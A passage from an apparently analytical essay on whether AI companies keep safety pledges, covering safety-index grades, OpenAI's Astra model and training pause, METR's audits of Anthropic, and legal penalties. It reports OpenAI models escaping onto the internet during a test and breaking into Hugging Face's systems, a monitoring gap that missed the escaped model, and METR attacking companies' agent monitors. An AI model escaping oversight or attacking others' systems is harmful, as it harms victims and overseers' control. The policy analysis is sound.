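| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release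 systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

The grades reflect the experts' opinions of a company's safety practices, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little and kept its promises could still get a failing grade. The panel also includes people who campaign for tighter regulation, such as the founder of Encode, a group whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in February. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new texts.

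### When a pledge seems to have changed conduct

Several companies now routinely test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, describes three kinds of cybersecurity test, explains the weaknesses of each, and builds on tests the company reported for earlier models. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every area of risk named in the White House list, and had signed agreements giving the government's US AI Safety Institute direct access to the models.

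The pledges may only partly explain what companies did afterward. Publishing test results also helps sell models, and the Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

The routine also has gaps. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said that it had run additional ones and that the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

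There is better evidence that thresholds can affect what a company does. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, but the model had passed the warning level on all three kinds of test. OpenAI therefore treated it as High and turned on safeguards against people who could use it for attacks. A company looking for an excuse to skip these safeguards could have called the evidence inconclusive. So although the Midas Project regards the launch as a breach, the framework did work, at least for the safeguards that nobody disputes.

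The most important case began in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out onto the internet during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

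At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring of the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

On 18 August OpenAI went further, disclosing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training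 after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and reported substantial delays to its research. It also slowed down while its revenue trailed Anthropic's. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion.

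It is less clear how much of this the framework caused. The restrictions on Astra follow from it fairly directly. But OpenAI attributed the training pause to both the evidence on Astra and the Hugging Face hack, and a company whose models have just broken into someone else's systems has reason to stop and fix its security whatever it has promised. The hack had also exposed a serious gap in the company's monitoring, which did not cover the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This account comes from *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

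Outsiders could not check the pause either. 刘 quotes online commenters who asked what evidence users would ever see that OpenAI had made its systems safer. Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly.

There were also doubts about who was applying the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it announced a rewrite on 18 August, when Astra might already have been Critical.

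On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The framework allows a release once the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership has the final say on whether they are. The episode is good evidence that a threshold can slow a company down for some weeks. OpenAI has not yet faced the much harder test of holding back a finished model for six months while rivals sell theirs.

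### Did reputation punish anyone?

There is little sign that customers punished Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause. Some weeks afterward, Gallagher put the company's revenue at close to $20 billion a year. By the end of July, Anthropic was telling investors that the annual rate had passed $65 billion, according to 刘. Revenue might have grown even faster if Anthropic had kept the promise, but any loss was too small to notice.

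The expert reviewers were not much harsher. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place in the index, although the reviewers urged it to reverse the change. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and from a D to an F, but the reviewers criticized it for much more than one honesty score, including a lack of evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The investors who were unhappy with OpenAI in August wanted faster growth.

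Reputation may still influence companies through staff, regulators or business partners, whose reactions are harder to observe than sales. But the clearest change of course in this record followed an accident with a named victim, when OpenAI paused training within weeks of the Hugging Face hack. In February, it had responded to a complaint about missing safeguards by defending its reading of its own rules.

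## What outside checks and legal penalties add

Customers and investors have done little to punish companies for weakening their promises, and outsiders often could not tell whether a company had broken one. Outside checks can reveal broken promises, and legal penalties can make breaking them expensive.

### Turning statements into verifiable claims

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) doubted that these gave the public much reason to trust the organisations. Principles bind nobody, and it is often unclear what they require in practice. Outsiders usually can't judge whether an organisation is following its principles, or do much if it isn't. Brundage and colleagues point out that passengers trust aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions behind airline safety, not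 because of the manufacturers' publicity. They did see one use in publishing principles, because a company that does so concedes that outsiders may judge it by them.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" urged developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument, even if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to qualify. A developer could instead say, "Two outside teams spent three weeks testing this model for biological risks before release," which is verifiable as long as someone can see the contracts and the test logs.

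They recommended ten mechanisms for producing or checking such evidence:

- Institutions: third-party auditing, red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing of reports about AI incidents.
- Software: audit trails, research into how models reach their outputs, and techniques that protect private data and models during training and use.
- Hardware: security features in AI chips, precise measurement of computing power, and public funding of computing power for academics, so that they can test companies' claims themselves.

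A third-party auditor sees material that the company would not publish, such as test records, internal documents and training data. An audit can support a claim about past or present conduct, for instance that the company ran the tests it describes. It can't show that the company will keep a promise to stop, although an auditor could later confirm that it did. An audit can fail because the company chooses what the auditor sees, or because the auditor depends on the company for future work. In 2020 there were also no established methods for auditing AI systems, and it was unclear who would pay.

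An audit trail is a log of the steps in building, testing and running a system. Developers can already log code changes, training runs and everything a model outputs, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Investigators can use the trail to check whether a safety test came before a launch, or to reconstruct how an accident happened. But they can't rely on it if someone can alter it, or if it has a gap where the problem occurred, as OpenAI's monitoring did in the Hugging Face hack.

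Measuring computing power could help outsiders check whether a company is holding a model back. Training a frontier model takes many chips, so records of chip use are evidence for or against a company's claim that it has paused a training run. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who notices that a company has more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncovers undeclared work. But in 2020 developers had no standard way to measure computing power, and differences in chips and number formats made totals hard to compare. A total also doesn't show what the chips were computing, so a company could stop one run and start a similar one under another name.

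Some outside checks now exist. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal AI agents by attacking them. These monitoring systems partly serve as an audit trail. METR has also seen internal figures on Anthropic's training compute, but the public has no comparable way to check a claimed pause.

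Companies still run most of the tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports published with new models, and found that 68 percent were internal. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

### Do companies act on the findings?

An outside check makes models safer only if the company acts on the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, collects 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154, or 86 percent, had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record.

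A response counted only if the company made a specific change, such as a new safeguard or access restriction, and publicly linked it to the finding. The study therefore misses any fix that a company made quietly, or made in its next model without saying who had found the flaw. Companies can have good reasons for keeping quiet about a weakness in their safeguards against biological weapons or hacking. So the 86 percent probably overstates how often companies ignored a finding. It still counts against their credibility, because a fix that outsiders cannot see gives them no reason to trust the company more.

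Governments did little to fill the gap. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They contrast this with the food, drug, transport and finance industries, and argue that formal response and follow-up procedures like theirs could make AI companies respond more consistently.

### METR at Anthropic

The value of an outside review depends heavily on the terms of access, as METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten working days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's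 internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions.

METR had much better terms for its next assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

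METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up in research from AI, but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the unpublished version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which would also be true of 1.2.

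METR therefore thought that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

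Readers of the November assessment still have to take a good deal on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

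A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but does not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

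With the evidence hidden, the public is mostly trusting METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement if METR has less to gain from a flattering answer, because in Crawford and Sobel's model a less biased speaker can credibly say more. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

But the company still decides which outside testers get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The White House accord apparently leaves that choice to the company too.

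Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

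OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge who is right. A company needs rules on what its staff may share, and the researchers may have broken them. But if employees can't tell what they're allowed to share, they are safest telling an evaluator as little as possible. An audit could then miss problems even if the company never meant to hide them.

### How law can attach to a promise

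California has the most direct method. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each company mostly decides what its framework says, including where to set thresholds, and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. So when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute was about a sentence that OpenAI had written itself.

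The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, even where no law deals specifically with AI. A safety promise could be deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. It is harder for the FTC to act against a company that drops a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid nothing when it settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. Trump left the FTC off his list of enforcers when he announced the accord, but in October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas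 to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena demands evidence and doesn't mean that the agency has found a violation.

A company that sells shares to the public also becomes liable to investors. Under US law, buyers can sue over an important false statement in the share registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its review, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that the review or the risk of lawsuits may have influenced the disclosure,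 but does not prove it.

Investors are an imperfect substitute for the public, though, because they sue when they lose money. If a company breaks a safety promise and its share price rises, its shareholders have little reason to sue, at least until an accident or scandal brings the price down.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these fines are for breaching the EU's AI Act, not for breaking pledges, and the two can require different things. A company could break a promise made at the White House without being fined in Europe, and it could also be fined there despite keeping all its promises.

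### Are the fines large enough?

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by releasing a model it had promised to hold back. A fine would deter it only if the expected penalty exceeded $100 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the company would keep at least $99 million even if it were certain of being caught. The attorney general would need to prove more than 100 separate violations for the penalties to exceed the gain.

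For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum is $600 million. If p is the chance of being caught and fined, the fine deters the breach when

p × $600 million > $100 million

so p must be above one in six. If the Commission imposed only half the maximum, p would have to be above one in three.

The estimated gain of $100 million may also be too low. At OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, a new model that raised revenue by only 5 percent would bring in about $110 million a month before costs, or $670 million in six months. Even a certain fine of $600 million might not deter a company from releasing such a model six months early.

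California's fine can still work when a promise costs little to keep. Publishing a framework or a test report costs far less than holding back a model, so a $1 million penalty may be enough to make a company publish. A formal investigation can also turn up evidence that customers and investors would care about. The fine by itself adds very little incentive to keep the promise to stop.

### When a binding promise becomes a weaker one

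If a company can be fined for not following its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove firm commitments from it. Critics of laws like SB 53 can therefore argue that making frameworks legally enforceable leads companies to promise less.

Anthropic's conduct gives this objection some support. To comply with SB 53, the company published a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further than the law required. This lets it keep its more ambitious promises separate from its legal duties. Within two months of the law taking effect, it also dropped its promise to pause, although its chief scientist blamed competition. A more innocent explanation for the two documents is that a company can try stricter or unfamiliar rules more freely if a mistake won't lead to legal action.

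Fewer promises may not be a bad result, however. If breaking a promise brings a penalty, a company that expects to break it has a reason not to make it, so the promises that remain are better evidence of what companies will do. A government could learn more from a short framework that a company has to follow than from a long one it can ignore, provided the penalty is large enough to deter companies that don't mean what they promise.

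Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, has defended flexible rules. The case for flexibility is that researchers are still learning how to measure these risks, and a law that fixed today's tests and thresholds could soon require companies to do the wrong things. Companies can improve a framework much faster than legislators can amend a statute.

Companies can weaken a voluntary commitment as quickly as they can strengthen it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said in its August report that its models may give significant help to such people but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording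 may well be a better measure of danger, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this improves the rule or lets the company avoid it. One remedy would be to keep the rules flexible but stop a company from loosening a threshold when its models are already close to it, unless an outside evaluator agrees.

### The antitrust problem

Companies could also make their promises jointly, because it takes a much smaller penalty to make a company keep a mutual promise than one it made alone. But agreements between rivals draw scrutiny under competition law, and a joint slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that competitors who share commercially sensitive plans could face antitrust problems, and advised them to set out exactly what they can and cannot share.

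On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Eleven days after the suit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the White House accord, which does not commit them to slowing down.
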